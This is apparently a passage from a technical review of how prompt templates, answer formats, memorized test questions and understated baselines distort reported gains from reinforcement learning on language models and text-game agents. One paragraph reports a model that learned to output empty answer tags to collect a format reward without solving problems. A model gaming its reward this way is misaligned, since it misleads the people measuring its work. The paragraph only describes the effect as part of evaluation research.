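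On the hardest task, putting one object next to another, the two-part agent with the rich prompt succeeded in 8 percent of attempts. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the agent's prompts repeatedly, keeping changes that improved its results, and success rose to as much as 77.5 percent. The rewriting model had a description of the game's physics that the agent lacked, so the new prompts could have given the agent new facts. Still, success rose by about 69 points without any change to the model's weights. Shu and colleagues' Sokoban agent gained 75 points from training, but a gain of that size does not by itself show that training was necessary.

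Information also matters more than wording in *TextAtari*. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, turned 23 Atari games into text and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with four kinds of prompt:

- a plain version with the aim of the game, the legal actions and a description of the current state
- a masked version, in which nouns such as "ghost" and "paddle" in the description became "item"
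- the plain version plus a short summary of the game's manual
- the plain version plus an extract from a game played by a skilled program

Manuals and demonstrations more than doubled scores on average, but the models remained below 10 percent of human performance in more than 90 percent of the scenarios. The masked version changes the wording but also removes information, since an agent that reads about two "items" may not know which one is dangerous. None of the three altered versions presents the same information as the plain one in a different template, as a test for prompt overfitting would need to.

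### Thinking first or answering directly

The think-then-act format is also based on the assumption that writing out reasoning helps. Li and colleagues compared agents that gave only an action, agents that reasoned first, and agents that also reviewed each finished game for use in the next one. Neither reasoning first nor adding reviews helped consistently, and the effects varied a lot between models and games. The reasoning agents also had worked examples and some memory of earlier moves, so their gains can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

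*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison on question answering, using a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the model scored 48.4 percent when it answered directly and 68.9 percent when it reasoned first. The same weights were also tested on predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in mathematical texts. On the easiest of three sets, the model was right 41.6 percent of the time when it predicted directly, but only 3.3 percent when it reasoned first.

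The answer format probably explains much of that loss. In the direct test, the software takes the token the model ranks as most probable. In the reasoning test, the model has to write the token in a marked place, and the instructions say that the token may begin with a space. At least during training, a prediction that left out that space received no reward. A model could therefore have a good idea of what comes next and still fail because it wrote the answer in the wrong form.

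Dong and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning to reason before predicting, and its accuracy rose to 45.1 percent. That is 42 points higher than the model scored before this training when it reasoned first, and 3.5 points higher than it scored when it predicted directly. The researchers report both starting scores. If they had reported only the reasoning score, the model would have seemed to learn almost from scratch a task it could already do in another format. The same misreading could happen with the mathematics model that scored zero under DeepSeek's template.

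They also tried seven wordings of the reasoning prompt before training. Accuracy ranged from 3.0 to 6.0 percent, far below the direct score. Trying more phrasings of a think-then-act prompt may therefore miss the most important comparison, which is with a prompt that doesn't ask for thinking.

### Whether a minimal prompt is neutral

A short, plain prompt is not necessarily neutral, though developers often use one as a neutral starting point, and Shu and colleagues present the plainness of theirs as a strength. A short prompt can mislead, as the BabyAI prompt does, and even an accurate prompt may suit some models better than others. In the ReAct experiments, renaming objects in the examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 27.6 to 1.6 percent, while GPT-3.5 Instruct improved slightly. Replacing real thoughts with generic encouragement raised GPT-4's score by 13 points and lowered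 Claude's by 27.

Sclar and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14 percent of the time. Good performance with a format on one model only weakly predicted good performance on another, and the researchers conclude that formats "may not be inherently good or bad".

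This complicates the baseline in *Thinking by Doing*, because some of the wide gap on the mazes between the in-house model and the public Qwen3-8B may come from how well the same instructions suited each model. It also complicates comparisons of one model before and after training. Training changes the weights, so for this purpose the trained model is a different model, and a template that was awkward before training may suit it very well afterward.

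### What training could do to the dependence

Experiments on frozen models can show that part of a score comes from the prompt, but they can't show what will happen when training changes the weights. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of levels under template A and 60 percent under template B, and training under A raises its score there to 80 percent. Its score under B could also rise to 80 percent, which would mean training had removed the dependence on the template. Or it could fall to 50 percent, which would mean training had reversed the dependence and made the model worse under B.

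The prompt's wording may still affect training. Dong and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each prediction during training and rewarded the correct ones. If all eight fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Before training, the model got at least one of eight attempts right on 8.5 percent of test predictions under the worst wording and on 19.0 percent under the best. If the training texts were similar, the model could at first learn from roughly the same shares of training predictions. The researchers used the worst wording for their main training run. They expected a better one to improve the final result, but left that experiment for later work.

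## Training under different templates

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning under three different templates. Its scores varied widely across the templates before training but were about the same afterward. The apparent gain from training therefore depended mostly on how poorly the template had suited the model beforehand.

### Three starting points, one finish

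The first template was DeepSeek's think-then-answer text, which Liu and colleagues call the R1 template. The second, from Qwen's own mathematics models, tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box using a typesetting command. In the third condition, the model received only the question.

A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was an attempt at an answer, however poor. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time without a template, and less often with one. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, which for them was the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek turned into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had the lowest answering rate of the models tested when given only the question. So the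 R1 template seems to have helped the model DeepSeek used it on, but hindered the Qwen2.5 models, which most other researchers used to try to reproduce DeepSeek's results.

Liu and colleagues then measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, and trained the smaller model under each template:

| Template | 1.5B model, start | 1.5B model, trained | Apparent gain | 7B model, start |
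|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9 | about 40 | about 32 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's | 24.2 | about 40 | about 16 | 26.5 |
| None | 33.1 | about 40 | about 7 | 38.2 |

The model and its final score are the same in the first and last rows, but a paper that reported only the first row would show a gain of 32 points, while one that reported only the last would show 7. About 25 of the 32 points (33.1 − 7.9) only recover what the model lost under the R1 template. Liu and colleagues describe this as the template destroying the ability and training then reconstructing it. Someone who has to use the R1 template still benefits from all 32 points, but most of them aren't evidence that the model learned any mathematics.

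The runs reached 40 only with suitable training questions. Under the R1 template, narrow question sets led to lower final scores. Under Qwen's template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gave the best result and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on the much harder test questions. Grade-school problems can't teach a model much competition mathematics. That run must have mainly strengthened reasoning the model could already do, which makes it the study's clearest case of elicitation.

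Liu and colleagues suspect that these models do so well with a bare question because Qwen's developers trained them on questions joined directly to their answers, so a question alone resembles the start of a training document. The developers report using question-and-answer data at that stage of training, but Liu and colleagues could not inspect it.

### Five prompts for one model

Training doesn't always remove the differences between templates. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems. Each copy had a prompt that told it to write a different kind of text before the answer, in its own tags. Four of the prompts called for ordinary reasoning, a plan, program code and relevant knowledge, respectively. The fifth told the model to use examples that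 did not exist. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 40.62 without any of these prompts.

| What the prompt requests | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.31 | 46.99 | 7.7 |
| A plan | 37.87 | 45.57 | 7.7 |
| Code | 37.50 | 46.62 | 9.1 |
| Knowledge | 40.23 | 43.99 | 3.8 |
| Imaginary examples | 26.05 | 47.60 | 21.6 |

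The 21.6-point gain in the last row is also inflated. With the imaginary-examples prompt, the untrained model scored zero on the coding benchmark because the software couldn't parse its code. The trained model scored 72.6, the same as the untrained model with no prompt. The increase from zero to 72.6 accounts for 14.5 of the 21.6 points. Compared with the untrained model's score without a prompt, the overall gain is 7.0 points.

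The trained models' averages are within 4 points of each other. Two of the mathematics tests have only 30 and 83 questions, so the highest average is weak evidence that its prompt is better. But the models wrote differently, generally in line with their prompts. The one trained to plan wrote numbered steps and then carried them out, and the one trained to recall knowledge began with definitions and formulas. The exception was the model trained with the imaginary-examples prompt, which referred to examples less than any of the others.

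The shared instructions in *Thinking by Doing* include a request for a plan. If training with such a request usually produces a model that plans, an agent may plan because of the instruction, even when it learned through practice how to make plans that succeed.

Results varied much more with other models. The template made a large difference for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialized in programming. Its average score rose from 31.26 to 44.89 after training with the reasoning prompt, but only to 33.61 with the code prompt. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B did worse after training. With the planning prompt, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, fell from 35.2 percent to zero. Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right tags, so the model could get half the maximum reward without solving any problems. It learned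 to produce the tags with nothing useful inside them.

### Memorized test questions

The comparison with no template is only fair if the untrained model worked out its answers rather than recalling them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the test questions. They cut off each MATH-500 question after 60 percent of its text and let the models continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the missing part word for word for 54.6 percent of the questions, and answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete questions correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a more recent benchmark, neither model completed any question exactly.

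This is hard to explain except by memory. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and wrote out the rest of the problem and solved it. Memory would also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60 percent of each question, completed a fifth of those from the 2024 AIME competition and none from the 2025 one.

Three of the five benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' averages show this kind of leakage, so the starting scores of 33.1 and 38.2 probably reflect some memorization. But the templates also seem to have disrupted real problem-solving, because removing them helped even on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems where Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of leakage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording of only one of its 272 questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 21.3 percent on Minerva Math with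 no template, 9.9 with Qwen's and 0.0 with the R1 template. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might remember a problem without being able to recite it.

Wu and colleagues found the same disruption with Qwen's official chat template. The two base models they tested scored roughly 20 to 28 points lower on MATH-500 with the template, while the versions trained to follow instructions dropped by less than 5. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning and judged that most of its apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

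The model may have reached its no-template score by reasoning or by remembering leaked answers. In either case, most of the 32-point gain was recovery of what the model could do before training rather than newly learned ability. Leakage is less of a concern for Sokoban, where software generates new levels for the test.

### Understated baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's scores for models before training with scores from the models' developers or a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores, and in several cases even the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. The researchers suspect that the starting scores were low because of unsuitable prompts and sampling settings, limits on output length, and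 software that failed to find answers in the replies. They argue that the gains reported over such scores could be achieved without changing the model's weights.

Their comparison uses scores from different publications without re-testing the trained models, and a better test might have raised those scores too. Their analysis therefore shows that the published gains are unreliable measures of what training added, but it doesn't show that training achieved nothing.

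One of the seven papers was by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that should have taught it nothing. One version rewarded any reply that contained a boxed answer, right or wrong. Another rewarded only particular wrong answers, and a third gave out rewards by coin toss. The untrained model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 with Qwen's default prompt. The researchers also tried changing the model's input or the opening of its reply without any training. The results can be set side by side:

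| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None, default prompt | 49.4 |
| Reply made to begin "Let's solve this using Python" | 64.4 |
| Meaningless placeholder text as the prompt | 68.8 |
| Training, reward for a boxed answer | 63.2 |
| Training, random reward | 70.8 |
| Training, reward for particular wrong answers | 73.5 |
| Training, reward for correct answers | 78.5 |

The placeholder result comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the Spurious Rewards team. The placeholder was lorem ipsum, the mock Latin designers use as filler text, and it outperformed every serious prompt the team tried. Training with correct rewards raised the model's score 29 points above its pre-training score with the default prompt, but only 10 points above its pre-training score with lorem ipsum. For random rewards, the gains were 21 and 2 points, and training with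 the format reward left the model below its lorem ipsum score. The trained models might also improve under a better prompt, so the differences from lorem ipsum aren't exact measures of what training added. The team reports that its training results hold across several prompts, although the starting scores vary a lot.

### How a random reward can raise a score

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the random rewards didn't teach Qwen2.5-Math-7B anything. Before training, the model already wrote Python code in 65 percent of its replies when solving problems, though it couldn't run the code. Replies with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent for those without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of replies with code to 95.6 percent.

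The push towards code may come from a detail of GRPO, the training algorithm that DeepSeek used and many others adopted. GRPO uses a limit called clipping, which typically stops a batch of attempts from moving a token's probability more than 20 percent above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which a few lucky rewards can easily reach, while a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push probabilities up as often as down, but clipping cuts off the upward pushes more for rare tokens than for common ones, so over many updates the model does more of what it already did most often. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a gain on average, although individual runs varied widely.

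Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler task, choosing between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO training strengthened whichever preference the model started with. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of the gains on mathematics as an open question. It lists clipping, leaked test questions and the general strength of the starting model as possible causes. Some researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter.

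Wu and colleagues favour leakage as the explanation. They found that random rewards gave no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, also suggest leakage. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. On the other side, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. But the leak that Wu and colleagues describe is in the test questions, so training on clean data wouldn't remove it.

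Under all of these explanations, the model's score can rise even if it learns nothing from the reward. Rewarding correct answers seems to do more. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code, as it did with random rewards, but later it wrote less code and became more accurate when it reasoned in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of real learning. In another experiment, they withheld the reward from any reply that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping, while the reward for correct answers still produced gains.

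### Answers in the expected place

Format can also affect how a finished response is scored. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a reported gain comes from where a model writes its answer. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered one science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained on mathematics gave the same answer in a box. Software that reads only boxed answers marks the first reply wrong and the second right.

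Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, once with answer-reading software copied from public code and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. The share of the gain due to format is then:

format share = (gain with public software − gain with the fixed program) ÷ gain with public software

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain was 30.6 points with software that reads only the box and 9.8 points with the fixed program, so the format share was (30.6 − 9.8) ÷ 30.6, or 68 percent. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the share was 82 percent. The share was 77 percent when language models read a sample of the replies in place of the fixed program.

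Asking for the box in the prompt reduced the share only to 79 percent. The untrained models often ignored the request, so stating the required format in the prompt doesn't make the comparison fair. The choice of scoring software mattered much more. On the same ARC-Challenge outputs, the gain was only 1.0 point with a program that also searches the text for answers, and there was a small loss with one that searches for a line beginning "Answer:". Lyu ran public scoring code on new outputs, so the 82 percent is not an estimate for any published result.

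That comparison used benchmarks outside mathematics, the subject of training, and its result doesn't carry over to mathematics. On two sets of mathematics problems, nearly all answers were in boxes both before and after training, so software that reads only the box measured almost the same gain as the fixed program.

An unfamiliar answer format may also interfere with training. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model reasoned less stably when the training prompt required "Answer:" instead of the model's usual boxed format. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' account of mismatched templates, but the team's summary doesn't quantify the effect.

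Lyu's method would also work for agents. If the in-house model in *Thinking by Doing* often wrote its maze moves outside the tags, researchers could find those moves by rereading the stored replies, without retraining.

### One attempt or a hundred

Even a gain that survives all these corrections may come from making existing successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for this by giving models many attempts at each question. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a question with probability p on each try, then its chance of at least one success is:

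pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while reducing the number of questions it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 5 percent of the time, and training raises the first to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per question, the average rises from 5 to 45 percent. With 128 attempts per question, the base model is almost certain to solve each at least once (1 − 0.95^128 ≈ 0.999), while the trained model solves only the first.

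Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their mathematics tests. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and does not give them new patterns of reasoning. They also found that models that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems their base models couldn't, so the measure can apparently detect a new ability.

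Both models in each pair received the same prompt, usually the one from training, with no worked examples. In an ordinary comparison this would be unfair to the base model, and Yue and colleagues note that base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless replies. Giving each model many attempts largely makes up for this. If only 3 percent of a model's replies are readable, there is still a 98 percent chance that at least one of 128 will be. Any remaining disadvantage from the prompt affects the base model, so it can't explain why that model did better.

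One objection is that one success in 128 attempts is a generous standard for ability. If a task needs ten correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right 60 percent of the time finishes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts (0.6^10). If training raises its accuracy to 95 percent per decision, it finishes in 60 percent of attempts. But even before training, the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so by pass@k it could already do the task. For anyone who needs an agent to solve a Sokoban level on the first try, training has changed almost certain failure into success more often than not. It seems wrong to say that such a model has learned nothing, even if every move it makes was possible before.

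The base model may also have guessed some answers correctly, because the answers to mathematics problems are often short numbers. To check, Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest questions it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions on GSM8K and for 5 of the 6 clear cases on AIME 2024, so the successes were mostly not guesses. These checks don't rule out that the model remembered solutions instead of reasoning, and AIME 2024 is one of the competitions with leaked questions.

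Wu and colleagues report the most direct counter-evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, using a reward that gave partial credit for close answers. After training with correct rewards, the model scored higher on unseen problems than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. The researchers think it learned to combine single steps it could already do into longer calculations. Sixteen attempts is fewer than the tens or hundreds at which Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the trained ones, so the two findings could both be true. But the arithmetic result weakens the claim that training never enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

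Later studies that try to remove format from the comparison have produced conflicting results. Lyu describes three from 2026. In two, *Reachability Is Not Realization* and *Pass@k Is Not a Property of a Model*, part of the gain from training remained after the researchers controlled the prompt format. In the third, Wang and Heckel first used a short round of reinforcement learning to adapt every model, including the base models, to the format and style of the test. The fine-tuned models' advantage then largely disappeared. But that extra round may have taught the base models more than format, which would make the original training look less useful than it was.

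### Beyond small Qwen models

Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are unusual. They can answer questions without a template, they have memorized popular tests, and the math versions often write code, which helps them. Random rewards had little effect on the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, or made them worse. Forcing replies to begin with a statement that the model will use Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 22.

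Some of this effect may be more general. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings appeared alone or inside a short template that began "Solve the math problem". The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the strings nor the rewards contained any useful information, so the difference had to come from the template. The paper suggests that the instruction brings out mathematical behaviour, which random updates sometimes strengthen.

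The starting model also affects how much ability training can bring out. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from reinforcement learning, but gained far more when it first had extra pretraining on mathematical text. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise link the field's contradictory findings to how well a model already fits the task.

Model size may also matter. Lyu tested one 32-billion-parameter pair separately from the main comparison, and its format share was only about 2 percent, compared with 82 percent for the smaller pairs. The larger base model already used the box nearly every time the prompt requested it, so training could improve its formatting only slightly. That pair also came from a different training recipe, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

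The agents in *Thinking by Doing* also differ from these models because they started from an in-house model that had already been fine-tuned. In Wu and colleagues' tests, instruction-trained models lost little performance with the official chat template, which they had seen in training. But the think-then-act prompt for the maze may have been much less familiar to the in-house model, which would help explain its very low starting score.

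The findings about new ability are also limited to the kinds of training that researchers have tested. Shao and colleagues restrict their claim about elicitation to the amounts of computing power typical of open-source projects, and the leading companies use far more. Yue and colleagues studied models that answer in a single reply, and they suggest that practice over several turns in an environment might take training beyond the base model. Shu and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent that way, so the results on mathematics are a reason to test its starting model with many attempts per level, but they aren't enough to predict the outcome.

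## Rewording the prompt after training

The most direct way to measure how much a model depends on its prompt is to train it under one template and test it under others. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) does this with small agents in two text games and calls the resulting drop in performance prompt overfitting.

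Their definition begins with a set of templates that all preserve the information in the game, in the sense that a perfect agent could earn the same reward under any of them. An agent trained under template Pᵢ shows prompt overfitting if the set contains some template Pⱼ for which

S(e, Pⱼ, w) is significantly lower than S(e, Pᵢ, w)

Here S is the expected reward. One bad template is enough to meet the definition, so the more templates researchers try, the more likely they are to find overfitting. The definition also leaves out the starting model, so an agent could count as overfitted even if switching to Pⱼ lowered its reward just as much before training.

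### One kitchen, five templates

In the first game, TWC-Medium, the agent tidies a room by putting a few objects where they belong. The second, BabyAI-Text, describes the BabyAI grid world in sentences and has six commands. Aissi and colleagues wrote four templates for each game and kept a fifth for testing:

| Template | How it presents the situation |
|---|---|
| P0 | Labelled lines: possible actions, goal, observation, inventory |
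| P1 | The same parts in a different order |
| P2 | Each part between an opening and a closing tag |
| P3 | Ordinary prose |
| P4 (test only) | New labels such as "What you see", another order, and an added context section |

In the kitchen game, P3 and P4 also include a sentence, missing from P0 to P2, explaining that misplaced objects should go back to their proper locations. If this sentence has any effect, it should help, so a worse result under P3 can't be due to missing information.

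The agents wrote no reasoning. The software took each possible action and calculated how probable the model found it as the next text:

score(a) = P(a | prompt)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in action a. The root keeps long actions from losing just because they are long. A two-token action with probability 0.09 and a four-token action with probability 0.0081 both score 0.3. The agent then picked an action at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. This is far from a think-then-act agent, but it makes the test cleaner in one way. Every choice is a valid command, so none of the loss can come from replies that the software couldn't read.

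Before training, two versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 78 and 780 million parameters, succeeded in no more than 45 percent of kitchen tasks under any template. After reinforcement learning under P0 alone, both succeeded in more than 90 percent under P0. Switching the trained agents to another template cut success by more than 30 percent in the worst cases, P3 in the kitchen and P2 in the grid world (a caption in the paper says "up to 30%"). Larger models lost somewhat less. Llama 7B scored 90 percent under P0 and between 72 and 79 percent under the other templates, and a 2.7-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 93 percent under P0 and between 74 and 89 percent under the others.

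Aissi and colleagues take this to suggest that training "only induces superficial updates". Their averages make that hard to accept for the kitchen game. Training the 78M model under P0 raised its mean success across the four templates from 28 to 80 percent. Since it scored over 90 under P0, it must have averaged nearly 77 under the other three, far above any of the untrained model's scores. Most of the gain carried over to templates it wasn't trained on. In the grid world, the same model's mean rose only from 25 to 38 percent, but the researchers note that it struggled to learn that game at all.

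Rewording the prompt can also slow an agent down in ways that success rates don't measure. One 780M agent finished a task quickly under P0, but under P2 it went back and forth between two actions four times before finding the right ones.

### How the models represent the templates

Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the prompts. A representation is a list of numbers that a model computes as it reads. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Prompts that described different situations in the same template had a similarity of about 0.99, while prompts that described the same situation in different templates had a similarity of only about 0.38 to 0.55, depending on the model. The models seemed to group prompts by template rather than by content.

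These figures are weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem, because they were almost the same before training. In the kitchen game, models trained on all four templates did about equally well with each one, though their representations of the templates were still just as far apart. So a model can play about equally well across templates without representing them similarly. Prompts in the same template also share all their fixed text, which would make their representations more similar even without overfitting.

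### Training on more than one wording

The obvious remedy is to vary the template during training. Aissi and colleagues compared this with a contrastive method, in which the agent plays only under P0 but a second training signal compares its representations of the same situation under all four templates. The signal penalizes the model by

max(0, d(same situation, two templates) − d(two situations, same template) + 1)

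where d is the squared distance between two representations. If the first distance is 5 and the second is 2, the penalty is 4. It reaches zero when the first distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. The success rates in the kitchen game, in percent, were:

| Training | Mean over P0–P3, 78M | Mean over P0–P3, 780M | P4, 78M | P4, 780M | P4, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 38 | – | – | – |
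| P0 only | 80 | 83 | – | – | – |
| All four templates | 88 | 87 | 77 | 80 | 66 |
| P0 plus contrastive signal | 94 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 76 |

The contrastive method did better on the unseen template with all three models. The 15-point advantage for the smallest model is large, although the score of 77 varied by 11 points between training runs. For the 780M model, the advantage is about the same size as the variation between runs. In the grid world, the 780M model averaged slightly higher with ordinary training on all four templates, at 85 percent against 82 percent with the contrastive method. Without P4 scores for the first two rows, we can't tell how much either remedy helped under a template that was new to every agent.

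The contrastive agent was also better at counting objects in written descriptions of household activity. It answered 52 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model, 13 percent for the agent trained on P0 and 25 percent for the agent trained on all four templates. Aissi and colleagues conclude that the other agents failed to acquire this knowledge. But the counting questions were also unfamiliar prompts, so the other agents may have known more than their answers showed.

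Later work is less encouraging about contrastive training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compared remedies on models learning to follow instructions, with no games or reinforcement learning. Mixing paraphrases into the training data raised accuracy most, while the benefits of contrastive training did not carry over to the test data. But for 57 percent of the weights, at least two phrasings of a prompt pushed in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the update. Similar conflicts may explain why Aissi and colleagues' agents trained on four templates did worse than single-template agents did on their own template. When all of a model's weights were trained, two methods that resolve such conflicts nearly halved the variation on individual questions.

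### Whether thinking first would help

An agent that reasons in writing might depend less on the template because it can restate the situation before it acts, for instance by writing that the box is left of the goal and the player has to get behind it. The original layout should matter less if the agent writes much the same restatement under every template and acts on it.

But the agent starts its restatement in response to the template's output instructions, and training has strengthened the restatement only after those instructions. Under new instructions, the agent might reason more briefly, in another style, or not at all. It also has to write a long reply in the required form, whereas Aissi and colleagues' agents only had to choose from a list. Thinking could therefore remove one kind of dependence on the prompt and add another. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need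 to give two agents the same training, one that thinks and one that doesn't, and test both on the same rewordings. The evidence from agents that write thoughts shows only that thinking doesn't eliminate the problem.

### New names for the same actions

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, changed the commands in ALFWorld and revised the instructions and worked example to match. They tested several agents built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all of which write a thought before each action. AgentGym and Agent-FLAN had trained on ALFWorld, largely by imitating example games, and AgentRefine had not. The success rates, in percent, were:

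| Agent | Original | "clean X with Y" becomes "clean X using Y" (also "heat" and "cool") | "go to" becomes "move to" | "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | No space before item numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGym | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| AgentRM | 54.5 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 48.5 | 49.3 |

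Xia and colleagues report average drops of 25.6 points for AgentGym and 30.3 for Agent-FLAN. These averages include the original test and a fifth condition in which they retrained the agents without the ALFWorld data instead of rewording the prompt. Across the four rewordings alone, the drops average 24.4 and 29.0 points, so the finding holds.

The last row is almost a control. In AgentRM, the ordinary Llama model, with no agent training, plays each game five times and a separately trained model picks the best attempt. This setup did nearly as well with the new commands as with the old ones. Picking the best of five could hide a small loss, but the new commands can't be much harder to use than the old ones, so the large drops for AgentGym and Agent-FLAN must come mostly from what they learned in training. With the commands reworded, both did worse on average than AgentRefine, which had never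 trained on the game.

Xia and colleagues suspect that the two agents had memorized which actions go with which instructions. But a narrower habit of writing "with" might be enough to explain the results of the first rewording. An agent that keeps writing it will fail every task that involves cleaning, heating or cooling, even if its plan is sound. *AgentRM* doesn't report how often that happened. The test in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) gives agents a chance to correct such a habit. Its software translates the new names into ones the game accepts, and answers any old name with an error message.

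*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) proposes a method for agents that use software tools. The method replaces every name with a neutral label, so "forecast(city, date)" becomes "function_01(arg_01, arg_02)" and the model has to rely on the descriptions. Training also penalizes the model if its choice of action changes between two versions of the same interface. Because the neutral labels stay in place after training, the method partly avoids the problem instead of solving it.

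### Lists of permitted actions

A model can also come to depend on information in the template. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four text environments, with and without a list of the actions the game would accept at each step. The list raised scores greatly in ALFWorld and in TextWorldExpress, a set of simple text games. It brought no similar gain in TextWorld, a set of cooking games, and it lowered the score in ScienceWorld, where the lists can become enormous. Cui and colleagues found that extra information of this kind could inflate success rates by up to 60 percent.

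They warn that agents trained this way may overfit by relying too heavily on the list. That seems likely, but they compared agents trained with the list to agents trained without it. A direct test of reliance would remove the list from an agent that had trained with it. Even then, a drop in performance would not be prompt overfitting as Aissi and colleagues define it, because the new prompt would contain less information. The list also helps untrained models. In TextWorld, the untrained Qwen3 model scored 39 percent with a prompt that listed the permitted actions, compared with 18 percent with a minimal prompt.

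### Trained reasoners under other templates

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, tested models that answer questions instead of acting in a game. Their method, MIFO, alternates reinforcement learning with imitation of written solutions. The training template is a long one that asks the model to analyze, explore, reassess and refine its thoughts before giving a solution. They then tested the finished 7-billion-parameter model, and rivals such as SRFT, under simpler templates. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, the broad set of exam questions:

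| Template at test | MIFO | SRFT |
|---|---|---|
| Training template | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Think and answer tags | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen's (reason step by step, answer in a box) | 45.3 | 44.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 40.6 |

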